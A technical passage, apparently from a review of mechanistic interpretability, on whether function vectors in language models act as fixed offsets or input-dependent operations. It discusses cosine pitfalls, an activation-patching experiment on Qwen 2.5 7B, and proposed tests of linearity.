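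Cosines are hard to interpret partly because all the vectors may share a large component, for example a signal to answer in one word. Suppose two task vectors are $c + d_1$ and $c + d_2$, where the shared part $c$ has length 3 and is at right angles to the task-specific parts, which have length 1. Then

$$\cos(c + d_1,\, c + d_2) = \frac{9 + d_1 \cdot d_2}{10}$$

The cosine is 0.90 if the task-specific parts are at right angles, and still 0.80 if they point in opposite directions. Raw cosines can therefore make all tasks look alike. Vectors for the same relation in different formats are nearly at right angles, but they may still share a component for that relation.

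Subtracting the average vector over all tasks removes $c$ from the task vectors, but it also changes the cosines between them. With only two tasks, the centred vectors always point in exactly opposite directions, and with six equally unrelated tasks, each pair has a cosine of −0.2. Distances between vectors avoid this problem because $c$ cancels when one vector is subtracted from another.

Even perfect measurements of this kind would, like the parallelogram test, compare one task's vector with another's, and so describe how the model arranges tasks. The three hypotheses are about how the state for a country relates to the state for its capital, and a regular arrangement of tasks is compatible with any of them.

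### A fixed direction or an operation that depends on the input

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, August 2026) reported an experiment that used a separate vector for each input instead of one average vector for the task. The experiment used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and three sets of 16 items: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The operations were next item, previous item and mirror image (the first item becomes the last, and so on). For next and previous, each set wraps around, so the first item follows the last.

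For one input, such as the number 3, Shan ran a "previous" prompt and a "next" prompt and subtracted the hidden states:

$$\Delta(x) = h(\text{previous}, x) - h(\text{next}, x)$$

The difference was then inserted into a "next" prompt from another set, always with an item five places further on. For the number 3, this item is the letter i, whose next letter is j. If the difference carries the change of operation, the model's answer should move from "j" towards "h". Because of the five-place shift, the inserted difference can't simply contain the right answer.

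Shan measured recovery on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model favours "h" over "j" as strongly as it does with a real "previous" prompt. The controls were differences for the wrong operation, 32 random vectors of the same length, and interventions that should change nothing. Two prompt wordings, three pairs of sets and six changes of operation gave 36 combinations. Shan fixed these combinations, the controls and the pass criteria before seeing the final test data, but kept the record private, so outsiders can't check it as they could a public preregistration.

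Five combinations passed in the first half of the data and three in the second. The only one that passed in both was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with the more explicit wording. Its recovery was 0.55, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors and 0.29 for the wrong operation, so about half the effect is not specific to the operation. The specific part was 0.37 in one direction between numbers and letters and 0.16 in the other. A rerun with different software reproduced the numbers exactly, which confirms the calculation but adds no new data.

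The test was meant to go beyond a fixed task direction, but its controls don't include one, such as the average of $\Delta(x)$ over all inputs. If that average worked as well as the separate differences, the dependence on the input would contribute nothing. A difference taken from 3 also had to work on the letter five places further on, so whatever made it work must be at least partly shared across inputs.

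The combination that passed also requires the same change for every input, since replacing "next" with "previous" always moves the answer back two places. Replacing "next" with "mirror image" moves it by a different amount for each item. Of the 36 combinations, 24 involve the mirror image, and none of those passed both halves, although many dropped out because the model couldn't do the tasks reliably enough. The result is therefore compatible with a fixed direction that means "previous instead of next".

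### Experiments that would separate the hypotheses

The most direct experiment is to fit an offset and a linear map to half the countries, with $s$ and $o$ from the same layer, and predict the output state $o$ for the other half. Inserting each predicted state into the model would show whether it then names the right capital. The linear map needs a strict control, because a matrix for GPT-J has almost 17 million entries and there are only about 200 countries. Fitting another map to randomly matched countries and capitals would show how much of the real map's success comes from flexibility alone. Hernandez and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by deriving $W$ from the model.

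The same method could test whether a function vector selects the same linear readout that demonstrations select. One would calculate $W$ twice, from prompts with demonstrations and from zero-shot prompts with the function vector inserted. If the two matrices made the same predictions for new countries, the readout would be the same. If the second matrix predicted badly even though the inserted vector worked, the vector would have to be triggering a nonlinear computation.

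Averaging two subjects would be another test of linearity. If a researcher replaces the state for "France" with the midpoint of the states for "France" and "Japan", a linear map would produce an output state halfway between those for "Paris" and "Tokyo". A nonlinear computation could instead switch abruptly from one capital to the other.

Inverting a relation can test whether its vector is an offset or only a trigger. If the vector for "next item" is an offset, subtracting it should give the previous item, and the vectors for "next" and "previous" should be opposites once what all task vectors share is removed. There is no reason to expect subtracting a trigger to do anything useful. Merullo and colleagues' capitalising vector passed a test of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. Todd and colleagues already have the two function vectors needed to run the test.

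An even simpler test would be to double the "next item" vector. If the vector acts as an offset, the model should answer "Wednesday" when given "Monday". If it acts as a trigger for the task, the model should still answer "Tuesday", but with more confidence, or produce nonsense if the doubled vector is too strong.

Finally, one could apply two relations in sequence, such as landmark to country and country to capital. Two linear maps give

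$$o = W_2(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2$$

and swapping them generally changes the result, whereas two offsets give $s + v_1 + v_2$ in either order. To keep the comparison fair, the experiment should use only landmarks for which the model gets both steps right separately, since Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models often fail to combine two steps they can each do. Relations that make sense in both orders, such as "next letter" and "mirror image" in Shan's sets, would show most clearly whether order matters. Starting from c, the next letter is d and its mirror image is m, while the mirror image of c is n and the next letter is o.
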